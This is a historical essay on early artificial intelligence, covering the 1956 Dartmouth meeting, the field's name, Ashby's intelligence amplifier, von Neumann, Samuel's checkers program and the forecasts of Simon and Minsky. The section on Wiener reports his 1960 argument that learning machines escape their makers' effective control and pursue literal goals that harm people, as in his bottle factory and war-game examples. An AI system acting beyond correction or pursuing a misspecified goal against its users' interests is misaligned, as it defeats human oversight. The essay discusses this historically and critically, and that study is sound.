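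Few people stayed long at the Dartmouth meeting. *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, by Grace Solomonoff, reconstructs it largely from notes made there by two participants, Ray Solomonoff and Trenchard More. The notes show that the meeting ran for about eight weeks, from 18 June to 17 August. In May McCarthy had told Morison to expect eleven people, six of them for the whole period, but only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout. Ray Solomonoff listed twenty people who came at some point, including Shannon, Rochester, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon, Arthur Samuel, Ross Ashby, Warren McCulloch and the mathematician John Nash. Between three and eight people attended on a normal day, and there were four throughout the fifth week.

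McCarthy gave two different explanations for this. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (McCarthy, 1987), he wrote that the money came in December, when most people already had firm summer plans, and that he did not believe the group spent all of it. He warned that he was writing from memory and had not looked at documents, and he remembered asking for $15,000. In an interview that Grace Solomonoff dates to 2011, he said that the foundation had not given "anywhere near enough money" for everyone to stay all summer. Morison's letter and the attendance notes are better evidence than either account, though both explanations could be partly right.

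Before the meeting Minsky had bet that the participants would arrive with "an unprecedented agreement on philosophical and language matters", but they spent part of one afternoon looking up "heuristic" in the dictionary. On 7 August McCarthy asked whether they would take up chess as a joint project, and Ray Solomonoff's notes record the answers. Minsky was "very much against chess" and preferred his own approach, a machine that would prove geometry theorems by drawing figures. Selfridge and Rochester would go along with McCarthy, but without enthusiasm. Julian Bigelow was tolerant of any approach but "not so optimistic" about how good thinking machines could be in a few years. No group project followed, and McCarthy later recalled "no real joint work". He wrote that people already working on AI mainly continued as before, while those who mainly worked on other problems did not take it up.

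The participants discussed self-improvement in a limited sense. Ray Solomonoff talked with Minsky about his paper on an "inductive inference machine", which was to improve itself by tracking how well its symbolic methods predicted. Alex Bernstein of IBM suggested that a chess program could study finished games and adjust its weights until it would have chosen the winner's moves. Both machines would get better at a task that someone had set them, which most people would call learning. Nobody in the quoted notes discusses a machine that designs a more intelligent machine.

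### Why "artificial intelligence"

McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly because an earlier title had disappointed him. He and Shannon had been collecting papers for a volume, and Shannon wanted a title that would not seem arrogant, which ruled out any phrase suggesting machine intelligence. They settled on *Automata Studies*. Many of the papers that arrived seemed "pedestrian" to McCarthy, and when he had to name the summer project he "wanted to nail the flag to the mast". He vaguely remembered seeing or hearing the term before, but nobody has found where.

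Grace Solomonoff, citing a later history of the field, gives another motive. She writes that McCarthy liked the name partly because it was neutral. It avoided the narrowness of automata theory and the link to cybernetics, which he thought too concerned with analog feedback. It also meant he didn't have to choose between accepting Norbert Wiener, the assertive mathematician who had defined cybernetics, as a guru and arguing with him. Holme and Tsvetkova (2025), in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, write more cautiously that the name was "allegedly a political choice" to stand out from neighbouring fields. McCarthy's 1987 account mentions neither Wiener nor cybernetics, so the evidence for this motive is weaker than its frequent repetition suggests.

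The term "artificial intelligence" was neutral about method, since it did not commit anyone to feedback, nerve nets or logic, but it was bold about the goal. Shannon, a respected engineer, thought it arrogant even to suggest that machines could be intelligent. An announcement that they would surpass people would have been far more provocative, and the four proposers did not make one.

The main alternative to the name "artificial intelligence" was "complex information processing", which Newell and Simon preferred. It describes what a machine does without comparing it to a person. *Building the Second Mind* (Skinner, 2012) says that the Dartmouth meeting rejected this term, though Newell and Simon kept using it for some years, according to McCarthy. "Cybernetics", "automata theory" and "thinking machines" were also available.

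The new name separated AI from cybernetics more sharply than the meeting did. Ray Solomonoff's list omits Wiener but includes Ashby and McCulloch, as well as Bigelow, who had written one of the founding essays of cybernetics with Wiener and Arturo Rosenblueth. Neuron nets were one of the seven topics, Shannon proposed to work on models of the brain, and Rochester was experimenting with simulated nets of neurons. Skinner thinks that the cybernetic approach stayed prevalent for several years afterwards. Minsky moved from neural nets to symbolic methods, and later credited Ray Solomonoff's paper with the change, but this was an unplanned effect of the summer.

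After the meeting, a mailing list for people interested in the subject defined the artificial intelligence problem, "for the present purpose", as getting machines to act in ways that "would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". Writers often quote this definition as if it dated from 1955 because some online copies of the proposal have the list attached. The definition uses people to decide what counts as intelligent behaviour but sets no upper limit, so it would include both a machine that played mediocre chess and one that beat everybody.

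### Replicating or exceeding?

In *From artificial to organic*, an opinion article in PLOS Digital Health, Ghimire and Ashkan (2025) claim that the Dartmouth scientists aimed at "replicating or exceeding human cognitive capabilities" in non-biological materials. Their only reference for the Dartmouth project is the proposal itself.

The first half of the claim is fair, because a group that assumes a machine can simulate every feature of intelligence is hoping to replicate human abilities, at least in the long run. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, reads the conjecture similarly and quotes it alongside Good's definition of the ultraintelligent machine. He calls the conjecture McCarthy's definition of artificial intelligence, which overstates it a little. The four proposers offered it as a working assumption, and they hoped for progress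 on "one or more" problems, which is much less than building a machine with every human ability.

The Dartmouth proposal does not directly state an aim of exceeding human intellect. The strongest indirect support is that the proposal includes self-improving machines among its goals, that Rochester wanted machines to escape their programmers' prejudices, and that the conjecture does not set human ability as a limit. This is compatible with an ambition to surpass people, but people without that ambition could also have planned to build machines that learn and have original ideas.

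The proposal may leave out wilder hopes because it was a grant application to a cautious foundation, and Morison's reply makes this more plausible. Ray Solomonoff's private notes are a partial check, since he had no sponsor to reassure when he wrote them. He wrote that the summer "wasn't very suggestive" and had shown him "how poor most thought in this field is". He allowed that "these guys may eventually invent a T.M.", meaning a thinking machine, by working on more and more interesting special problems. This guarded prediction does not mention a machine that thinks better than people. However, Grace Solomonoff prints only extracts, most of them from one man's papers, so somebody may well have said more in conversation.

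Historians have been more interested in how the meeting helped establish the field as an institution. Kline (2011), in *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, uses unpublished archives to examine how AI developed alongside neighbouring fields. Grace Solomonoff borrows the phrase "a piece of AI mythology" from his article to describe the sceptical view of the meeting. Skinner concludes that the meeting changed no participant's research direction but established the concept and name of AI. Thomas Haigh sees the name as a brand, and McCarthy's recollections support this. McCarthy admitted that the scientific results were meager, but he thought the name had helped in 1958, when he and Minsky asked for a laboratory at MIT and got an enthusiastic reception "rather than a blank stare".

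The proposal also mentions automation. Its biographical note on Rochester describes him as concerned with getting machines to do "tasks which previously could be done only by people", which was ordinary business for IBM. These practical motives don't rule out a larger one. McCarthy could have wanted a grant, a discipline and a laboratory because he wanted machines to be intelligent, and he wrote that the name "artificial intelligence" expressed the field's "long term goal".

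The historians' evidence does weaken Ghimire and Ashkan's claim that the whole group had a single goal. The participants could not agree on a joint project and never issued a report.

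## Whether a machine can outdo its maker: Ashby, Samuel and Wiener

The best-known objection to intelligent machines dates from the 1840s, more than a century before the Dartmouth meeting. The English mathematician Ada, Countess of Lovelace, made it in a memoir on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything, but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

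Anyone who hoped to build a machine that exceeded people had to answer Lovelace. Her remark allows for the pocket calculator, which applies a method that people know and could apply themselves, given time. But there are many problems that nobody knows how to solve, and if she was right, nobody can tell a machine how to solve them either. The machine would be useless for those problems, even if it were faster than people at the ones they understand.

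The objection makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a machine carries out only its programmer's instructions, which is true of any program as long as the hardware works. The second is that the machine therefore cannot achieve anything its programmer couldn't. The good replies of the 1950s mostly accepted the first claim but denied that the second follows from it.

In his 1950 paper, Turing agreed with Douglas Hartree, who had quoted Lovelace's remark and added that it did not rule out a machine that learns. Turing thought the evidence available to her had given her no reason to expect one. He also answered a variant of the objection, that a machine can never surprise us. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he wrote, mainly because he was careless in working out what they would do. A programmer can write every instruction without knowing what the machine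 will do as a result. Turing thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once.

But even a badly written program can surprise people, so defending the aim of exceeding them meant explaining how a machine's results could be *better* than its maker's. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) acknowledged that a chess machine might well defeat the designer of its program, and added that an annoyed designer could easily weaken its play. Two years later the psychiatrist Ross Ashby wrote a philosophical paper on the possibility of a machine defeating its designer.

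### Ashby's selection argument

Ashby's "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?" appeared in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in 1952. The question bears on theology, because the Argument from Design infers God's existence from the assumption that a thing cannot show more design than its maker put into it. According to the editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected papers, he answered that a machine can show more design than its designer supplied if it is built to use information from its own experience. In that case, he held, its true designer is the combination of its builder and the environment that informs it.

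Ashby gave a fuller argument in "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", published in *Automata Studies* (1956). He proposed to consider "a mechanistic system for the solution of problems that are beyond the human intellect", and thought that people of average ability could start building one at once. Nine years before Good's paper, Ashby had explicitly stated the aim of exceeding human intellect, which the Dartmouth proposal had not done.

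His reason was political as much as scientific. Ashby wrote that people had built a civilization beyond their understanding and that it was getting out of hand. Looking for a genius to run it would not help, since intelligence tests had found nobody with an IQ above 200. He compared the search to a Roman plan to breed stronger slaves, when what the Romans needed was the steam engine. A modern workman has a thousand horsepower at his disposal, while his own muscles provide about a tenth of one. An intelligence amplifier of the same ratio, Ashby wrote, would give a brain-worker an IQ of a million. (This number means very little, because an IQ score compares a person with other people and does not measure a quantity that one could multiply. The argument does not depend on it.)

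Ashby's argument begins with the claim that solving a problem means *selecting* an answer. Correct answers are easy to produce by chance. A doodling child might write cos²x + sin²x = 1, which has 13 symbols and can be specified with 73 binary digits if each symbol is one of 50 signs. Ashby calculated that if the left and right turns of the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air are read as a code, they spell out the formula more than a hundred thousand times a second. But the child and the air produce false formulas just as readily, so neither is a mathematician. When the child learns some mathematics, he stops writing the false ones, which makes him "not more but less productive".

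Ashby measured selection by the number of alternatives. One bit of selection is a choice between two equally likely options, and each further bit doubles the number of options. If a man needs a plumber, knows only Brown and Green, and decides on Green, he makes a one-bit selection. His secretary, who then looks up Green's number in the directory, also selects Green, but from 50,000 entries, which is a 15.6-bit selection.

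The last step is that a person can select the thing that does the selecting. A gardener can choose a sieve to pick out the stones, and directors can appoint a personnel manager to choose the staff. Ashby compared this to a stoker who keeps a whole factory running. The stoker uses his small power only to put coal in the furnace, and the coal supplies the large power. The factory gives out more work than the man puts in, which a medieval engineer would have sworn was impossible, yet energy is conserved throughout. In the same way, a designer can use a little selection to set up a machine that does much more selection.

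To build such a machine, the designer specifies the conditions that a solution must meet and makes the machine keep changing until they hold. Ashby had already built a small example, the homeostat, which consists of four boxes of components that act on one another. Its goal is to bring four needles to rest at the centre. A bystander may set the connections any way, and if the needles fail to settle, the device tries new settings until they do. Ashby had given it about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers without working out which would succeed. The homeostat shows that the principle works, but centring four needles is a task within the reach of human intellect.

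For a larger example, suppose a designer wants a divisor of a very long number and knows that exactly one of 1,048,576 candidates will do. Finding it is a 20-bit selection, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The designer supplies only the test, which is to divide and check for a remainder. A machine that tries the candidates in turn will need about half a million trials on average, which takes just under nine minutes at a thousand a second. If the designer chose this problem from sixteen possible ones, he made a four-bit selection and the machine made a 20-bit one.

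A critic could reply that the test already determines the answer, so the designer unknowingly supplied all 20 bits. In one sense this is right, because only one candidate passes. Ashby gets his amplification by measuring the designer's choice against a short list of problems and the machine's choice against a long list of candidates, and different lists would give a different ratio. But Lovelace's objection still fails because, as Turing had pointed out, knowing a fact is different from seeing what follows from it. A person can state a test without knowing what will pass it, and a machine can then find an answer that the person never could.

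Despite its name, the intelligence amplifier chooses its own moves. A person sets the goal, and the machine then proceeds "without further reference to the designer". The engineer Douglas Engelbart took up Ashby's idea in the 1960s with a different aim, which was to give people tools to think with. Time's *Science* column made Ashby sound milder than he was by reporting that he believed machines could "at least" amplify human intelligence, as a bulldozer's engine amplifies its driver's muscles.

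### Where the test comes from

The argument depends on having a good test. For the divisor, the test is a line of arithmetic and is never wrong. But Ashby mainly had social problems in mind. His sample conditions were fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income above £500 a year. A government could meet all three by conscripting the unemployed and locking everybody in at night, and a machine that searched for any arrangement meeting the conditions might well stop there. The designer could add a condition to exclude this, but he would need much of the understanding of society that the machine was meant to replace in order to know which conditions to add.

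The difficulty varies by field. A mathematician can often check a proof she could not have found, so she could confirm that a machine had exceeded her at finding proofs. It is much harder to say in advance what would make a constitution or a scientific theory good, and people may fail to recognize the best answer if it lies beyond the human intellect.

The quality of the test also determines how long the search takes. Ashby spent the second half of his paper on the objection that the search would take forever. He estimated that in a chess position with ten pieces on each side and six possible moves for each piece, finding the best next two moves for both players would take nearly a billion billion years at a million possibilities a second. He seems to have let all ten pieces move at every turn. Under the actual rules, a player has about 60 moves to choose from each turn, which gives about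 13 million sequences and would take 13 seconds at the same speed. His general point, that such searches soon become hopeless, still holds.

Ashby suggested several ways to shorten the search. One is to work with a model instead of the real thing, as Leverrier and Adams did when they found Neptune by calculating on paper rather than searching the sky. The most powerful is to choose each part of an answer separately. If an answer has a thousand parts with a hundred options for each, testing every combination is hopeless even at a trillion tests a second. Choosing one part at a time takes only 100,000 tests, or a little over a day at one test a second.

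But this works only with a test that can judge each part by itself. In the example of the million candidates, if the test can only accept or reject a single candidate, the machine needs half a million trials on average. If each trial could rule out half of the remaining candidates, 20 would be enough. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the better test, which the designer has to find. Ashby believed that social and economic systems often divide into parts in the way he needed, but admitted that nobody had explored this adequately. His paper began by announcing that building could start today, but ended by claiming only that the possibility of success "is still open".

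### Von Neumann's threshold

The amplifier finds answers to problems that someone has set. John von Neumann had asked a few years earlier whether a machine could build a better machine. The apparent obstacle is that a machine would have to contain a full plan of its product as well as the equipment for making it, so it should be the more complicated of the two. Each generation would then be simpler than the last.

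lukeprog's timeline quotes von Neumann's answer of 1948. He thought that "complication" probably does degenerate in this way at its lower levels, but that above a certain minimum, automata can reproduce themselves "or even construct higher entities". In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949 he went further. Above the critical size, he said, the process could become "explosive" if properly arranged, with each automaton producing others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself".

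lukeprog says this came very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion, which Good put forward later. It is close in form, but von Neumann was talking about complexity. A more complicated machine can easily be a stupider one, as anyone who has inherited a tangled computer program knows. The vague word "potentialities" has to cover the whole distance between the two ideas. Nor do these passages say how high the threshold is or what counts as a proper arrangement.

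Living things are good evidence that such a threshold exists, since human beings descended from very simple organisms. But that took billions of years and happened without anyone intending it. Von Neumann's claim is most useful against the general principle behind the objection, that a maker must always be superior to what it makes. If he was right, that principle is false, though a machine that could build its superior was still a long way off.

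### Samuel's checkers program

Unlike Ashby and von Neumann, Arthur Samuel had a working program that beat its author. He trained as an electrical engineer, worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories and taught at the University of Illinois before joining IBM in 1949, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel*. His checkers program appeared on television on 24 February 1956. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, IBM's president, Thomas Watson, arranged a showing for shareholders and correctly predicted that the company's stock would rise fifteen points.

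The program looked some moves ahead, scored each position it might reach, and played towards the best one. It calculated the score by multiplying features of the position, such as the number of pieces gained and how freely its pieces could move, by weights and adding the results. The weights determined, for example, whether it chose a move that won a piece but left its other pieces hemmed in, or one that won nothing but kept them mobile. Samuel did not know the right weights.

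Samuel tried two ways of making the program learn. In rote learning, it saved the positions it met together with their scores. When a saved position turned up again during a search, the program could use the stored score instead of working it out, which let it look further ahead in the same time. After saving about 53,000 positions, it became what Samuel called a "better-than-average novice". It was good at openings and endings but weak in the middle of the game.

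The other method was to change the weights. The program played against a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed, and adjusted its own based on what happened. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel reported that a computer could learn in this way to play better than the person who wrote the program, after only 8 or 10 hours of playing time. He had given it the rules, a "sense of direction" and an incomplete and partly redundant list of features. He had not specified whether each feature was good or bad for the player.

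This is a counterexample to the second of Lovelace's claims. Samuel could not have ordered the machine to play better than he knew how, yet it did. The example also fits Ashby's scheme, since Samuel supplied the features and a way of judging success, and the machine selected the weights.

Checkers, however, suits a designer about as well as any problem can, because its rules determine who has won and so provide a perfect test. *Arthur Samuel*, an obituary in AI Magazine, notes that checkers players also had many volumes of annotated games that distinguish good moves from bad. With these, Samuel could test single moves as well as whole games, which is what Ashby's faster search needs. Nobody could have compiled such volumes for problems beyond the human intellect, because the annotations come from human experts.

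Beating Samuel also did not mean the program could beat everyone. In 1961 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who were editing an AI anthology, asked him for the program's best game, and he decided to try it against a strong opponent. He chose Robert Nealey, whom the University of Alberta describes as a blind checkers champion from Stamford, Connecticut. The program won in 1962. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* calls Nealey a "self-described" checkers master. Players were classed as minor, major or master, and apparently only Nealey himself ranked him as a master.

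Journalists nevertheless reported, falsely, that the program had beaten a master and even that it had solved the game. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel described great improvements but conceded that the program was "still unable to outplay checker masters". According to the University of Alberta, no program held the human world championship until Chinook won it in 1994. At least 35 years passed between a program that could beat its author and one that could beat the best players, even in a game with simple rules and a perfect test of skill. The step from outdoing one's maker to outdoing people in general is much larger than the usual phrasing of the question suggests.

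### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Norbert Wiener took the checkers program as a warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, which he gave as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959 and published in *Science* on 6 May 1960 (Wiener, 1960). He attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, arguing that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers" and that this could make them dangerous as well as effective. IBM's learning programs could already defeat their programmer. People who had played against them found their tactics original, and Wiener thought even the weights they arrived at showed originality. He concluded that such machines had escaped from the "completely effective control" of the man who made them.

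Wiener's main argument is about speed and does not require machines to be more intelligent than people. People control things by feedback, watching what happens and correcting it. If the thing moves faster than they can watch, the correction comes too late, as when a driver reacts only after the car has hit the wall. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. The operator may have an off switch within reach and still not know in time to use it.

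If nobody can correct the machine while it runs, its goal has to be right from the start. Wiener pointed to stories in which magic grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A more serious case was a machine that learns from war games to decide when to push the button. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine could win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart". Ashby's argument has the same gap, because a powerful selector with a bad test will find something that passes the test, even if the result harms the people who have to live with it.

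Wiener's other argument is weaker. He said that we want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He argued that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters, and that as machines operate at a higher level, Samuel Butler's catastrophe of machine rule comes "nearer and nearer". But Greek slaves had wants of their own before any Roman bought them, and Wiener did not explain why a machine would have any. Without them, it has no reason to dominate its owner. He also thought the brain was far better than machines in the higher areas of logic, and that for a long time it would stay ahead at some level, though that level might keep rising.

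Samuel replied in *Science* on 16 September. He wrote that "a machine is not a genie" and that it has no will. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes him as adding, "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in". The extract in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* includes an exception for malfunctions. According to Samuel, any intentions that a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that the machine derives from them by rules the programmer has specified. He argued that anyone who believed otherwise had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

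Samuel's wording is almost identical to Lovelace's, which is odd given the program he had written, but he was defending only her first claim, that the machine carries out its instructions. He had written the rules the program used to adjust its weights, so in his sense he had put the weights in, even though he could not have predicted them. He had no reason to deny that the program could beat him, since he had published that result the year before.

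Samuel's reply works against the argument about slaves. His program improved for hours without wanting anything, which shows that a machine can outdo its maker at a task without having ambitions. The reply doesn't answer the argument about speed, because the bottle factory has no will either and still ruins its owner by doing exactly what he told it to do. Samuel's mention of subsidiary intentions even helps Wiener's case a little, since a programmer is most likely to overlook the goals a machine derives for itself.

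Turing had already been willing to consider something like the second option in the choice between magic and an illusory will. He asked who could be certain that their "original work" was not simply the growth of a seed planted by teaching. If learning from a teacher does not disqualify a person from having original ideas, Samuel needed a further reason why it should disqualify a machine.

Neither man settled the matter for the public. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, assured social scientists that the subject was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, told readers of Fortune that a computer's conclusions are the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it. This is true, but it doesn't show whether people could have reached those conclusions themselves.

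Samuel returned to the dispute in 1981, after Wiener's death, when he commented on a 1952 article in which Wiener had been much calmer about automation. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) attributed this calm to Wiener's belief that computers would always be severely limited, and pointed out how far they had since exceeded those limits. He nevertheless called Wiener's later worries an "almost paranoid obsession" and judged them "largely unjustified", because computers had done a great deal of good. Two decades without a disaster are some evidence for Samuel's view, but mostly about the computers of those decades. Wiener's warning was about machines that learn and act too fast for anyone to correct them, and he gave no date for it.

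## Researchers' forecasts, 1957 to 1972

Norbert Wiener attached no date to his warning, but from 1957 on, Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Marvin Minsky publicly predicted what machines would be able to do and roughly when. People have since quoted these forecasts as proof that the founders of AI were wildly overconfident. The forecasts are also evidence of what the founders hoped to build, because predicting a machine involves saying something about how capable it will be.

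### Simon and Newell's four predictions

On 14 November 1957 Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. (Operations research uses mathematics to make practical decisions, such as how to schedule a factory.) Simon and Newell (1958) published the address as a joint paper, *Heuristic Problem Solving*, and cited the verse in Genesis where the voice is Jacob's but the hands are Esau's.

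Simon discussed problems that operations research could not yet handle. According to the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), he called a problem well-structured if people can state it explicitly in numbers and solve it by known and feasible methods. A problem is ill-structured if it involves words rather than numbers, as in drafting a sick-leave policy, if its goal is vague, as in judging the quality of a school system, or if nobody has a workable procedure for solving it. Simon thought that most executive decisions were ill-structured, so his audience had been more useful to factory managers than to vice-presidents.

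He told them that this was about to change. Heuristic programs, he said, could now solve ill-structured problems in a limited area, and "intuition, insight, and learning" no longer belonged only to humans. He warned that successful examples were "still very few". One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and the Logic Theorist, then less than two years old, could find proofs. A computer at one manufacturer designed small electric motors from customers' specifications, and the ILLIAC at the University of Illinois composed music in what he believed was Palestrina's counterpoint.

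On the strength of these programs and the speed of research, Simon made four predictions for the next ten years.

| Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | November 1967 | May 1997, if beating the champion in a match is enough |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem | November 1967 | Half met in 1996, when a program proved a conjecture that a person had posed; not fully met by the early 2000s |
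| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | November 1967 | No agreed date |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs | November 1967 | No agreed date; still hard to judge in 1997 |

The predictions concern different aims. A machine that became chess champion would exceed everyone, but only at chess. One that proved an important theorem or wrote good music would match able specialists. The prediction about psychology concerns simulating human thought, since a program can serve as a theory of the mind only if it works as the mind does. Writers sometimes quote only part of this prediction, but Sullivan (1997) gives the full wording in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*.

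Simon concluded by saying that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". This is a much larger claim than the other four, and the ten-year limit doesn't apply to it. Roitblat treats it as a definition of general intelligence. It does describe a machine that can work on every kind of problem people work on, but it doesn't specify how well, so the machine could be worse than people at all of them, or better. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization, finds it unclear what Simon meant, though he thinks the remark sounds optimistic about highly general systems within a few decades.

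The chess prediction is the easiest to check. According to Hoekenga's *Mind over Machine*, IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, on 11 May 1997 in a six-game match. Sullivan noted that autumn that the official title was not at stake. The encyclopedia entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* reports that Simon said he had been off by a factor of four.

The closest match Sullivan could think of for the theorem was a result from 1996, when a program at Argonne National Laboratory solved an algebra problem that Herbert Robbins had posed in the 1930s. Robbins had supplied the statement, so the program proved the theorem but did not discover it, and Simon had predicted both. Colton, in *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, applied the same two requirements to the whole field. He found that computers had discovered important conjectures and had proved well-known results,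 but that no computer had both discovered and proved a theorem that mathematicians accept as important. His survey dates from the early 2000s, and computers have done a great deal of mathematics since then, so it can only show that the prediction was at least 35 years late.

The other two predictions, about music and psychology, are too vague to score. By 1957 someone Simon called a competent judge had already given a favourable opinion of the ILLIAC's music, but Simon did not say how many critics would have to agree. Sullivan left the music prediction open and found the psychology one hard to assess, though he thought computer models of thought had become influential.

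Richard Bellman objected to the predictions at once. Simon and Newell (1958) replied to him in *Letter to the Editor*, and by their account he thought the predictions "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". Simon never gave them up. In the emails about the chess prediction that Rapaport and Simon (1998) exchanged, he called all four "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in an equivalent position he would make them again, for the same reasons. It is hard to agree that they succeeded, because every prediction included the deadline "within ten years".

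Chess turned out to be a poor guide to the larger claim. In a 1983 book quoted by Muehlhauser, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recalled that the first AI researchers expected that getting to the essence of great chess would mean reaching "the core of human intellectual behavior". But Roitblat points out that the chess programs that succeeded only had to search a tree of moves and countermoves. In 1957 chess counted as ill-structured because nobody had a workable procedure for playing it well. It still had a clear goal, unlike a sick-leave policy, which has no clear test of success. Ashby's intelligence amplifier had run into the same difficulty, and none of the programs Simon listed had overcome it.

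### "Any work that a man can do"

The forecast that people quote most often is from 1960, when Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". On its own, this sounds like a promise that by 1980 machines would match people at everything and take all their jobs. An article in Communications of the ACM on technology and job losses quotes the sentence with an ellipsis in place of "within twenty years", and asks whether Simon was right even if his timing was off. (American Heritage's version of the forecast, which falls due in 1985, would fit a statement made in 1965.)

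In the passage around the sentence, which Muehlhauser quotes, Simon was working out which occupations people would have in 1980, using the economic doctrine of comparative advantage. According to this doctrine, the best division of work depends on how much better a machine is than a person at one job compared with others, even if the machine is better at all of them. Suppose that in an hour a machine can check 100 invoices or load two trucks, while a man can check ten invoices or load one truck. The machine is faster at both, but loading a truck takes it half an hour, in which it could check 50 invoices. The man takes an hour to load a truck, in which he could check only ten. A firm that needs both jobs done will therefore get more done if the machine checks the invoices and the man loads the trucks.

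Simon began the famous sentence with "Technologically" and the next one with "Economically". He predicted that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in work that involves handling rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, in "some kinds of nonprogrammed problem solving", and in services that people have to provide face to face. They would be "somewhat less involved" in the daily work of an organization and somewhat more involved in maintaining the system that did it. This mild forecast of how jobs would change is almost the opposite of what the famous sentence suggests on its own.

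The passage may also weaken the technological claim, though this is less clear. Muehlhauser thinks it does, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many areas. But people could keep one even if machines were better at everything, as the invoice example shows, so Simon could have written what he did about jobs and still expected human-level AI by 1980. His list is a better reason for doubt. If he thought machines would have their smallest lead in problems with no set procedure, he probably did not imagine them as brilliant thinkers. The word "capable" would also cover a machine that did such work slowly and at great expense. In either reading, the sentence predicts only that machines will match what a man can do, not that they will exceed it.

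### Minsky in 1961 and 1967

In 1961 Minsky, then 33, said he was very optimistic about the eventual outcome of the work on machine problem-solving, and made a cautious prediction: "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." This was four years before I. J. Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine. Minsky's prediction concerned general intelligence, whereas Samuel's program had beaten its author at one game.

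The statement is limited evidence of an aim, because Minsky wrote "may" and was describing where the work could lead, not why he was doing it. Still, he seems to have welcomed the prospect of more intelligent machines, which Turing had called a danger, since he mentioned it while explaining his optimism. He also believed that "Simon and his colleagues share this view", but this is second-hand evidence about Simon, whose own forecasts of 1957 and 1960 went no further than equality with people.

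In 1967 Minsky made a more confident but less ambitious forecast. He was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Machines could meet this forecast without surpassing people in any area, and "few" allows for exceptions. If a generation is thirty years, the deadline was 1997. At about that time, according to American Scientist, Minsky told an interviewer that the field had not progressed very far toward a truly intelligent machine and that "the true majesty of general intelligence still awaits our attack".

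Minsky's published forecast of 1967 also casts doubt on the remark about pets that American Heritage says he made that year. If he thought machines would take a generation to enter most fields of intellect, he is unlikely to have expected them to look down on us in ten years.

The evidence for John McCarthy's early expectations is weaker, because it is a secondhand account written 25 years later. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that when McCarthy started his AI project at Stanford in 1963, he hoped to have a fully intelligent machine within ten years. Moravec thought this had been a plausible goal at the time. By 1977 McCarthy was more guarded. He told a reporter that the work needed conceptual breakthroughs, specifically "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and might take from five to 500 years. Good also moved his forecast back, from 1978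 to about 1994.

### Pierce and Shannon in 1961

At a panel discussion in 1961, parts of which Muehlhauser reproduces, McCarthy and Minsky argued with a sceptic, John Pierce, executive director of research at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Pierce opened his lecture by saying that he was no expert on computers, and then described the limitations of the AI programs of the day. McCarthy answered that Pierce was right about present applications, but that his general picture was "almost completely false" because he was judging by existing computers and by practices already going out of date. Pierce said that he was "not at all converted" and replied to McCarthy point by point.

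Minsky then turned to the IBM 704 computer. He said that in two years it had come to solve problems an order of magnitude more difficult. Since this was the same model of computer, the improvement must have come mainly from its programs. He thought it possible, though he doubted it, that a 704 with a larger memory "could be as intelligent as man in fairly broad areas". He was also ready to bet that with the right program it could read printed letters faster than a person. The Dartmouth proposal had likewise named writing the programs as the main obstacle. According to Muehlhauser, a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone does arithmetic 2.9 million times as fast as a 704, which suggests how much Minsky and the proposal may have underrated hardware.

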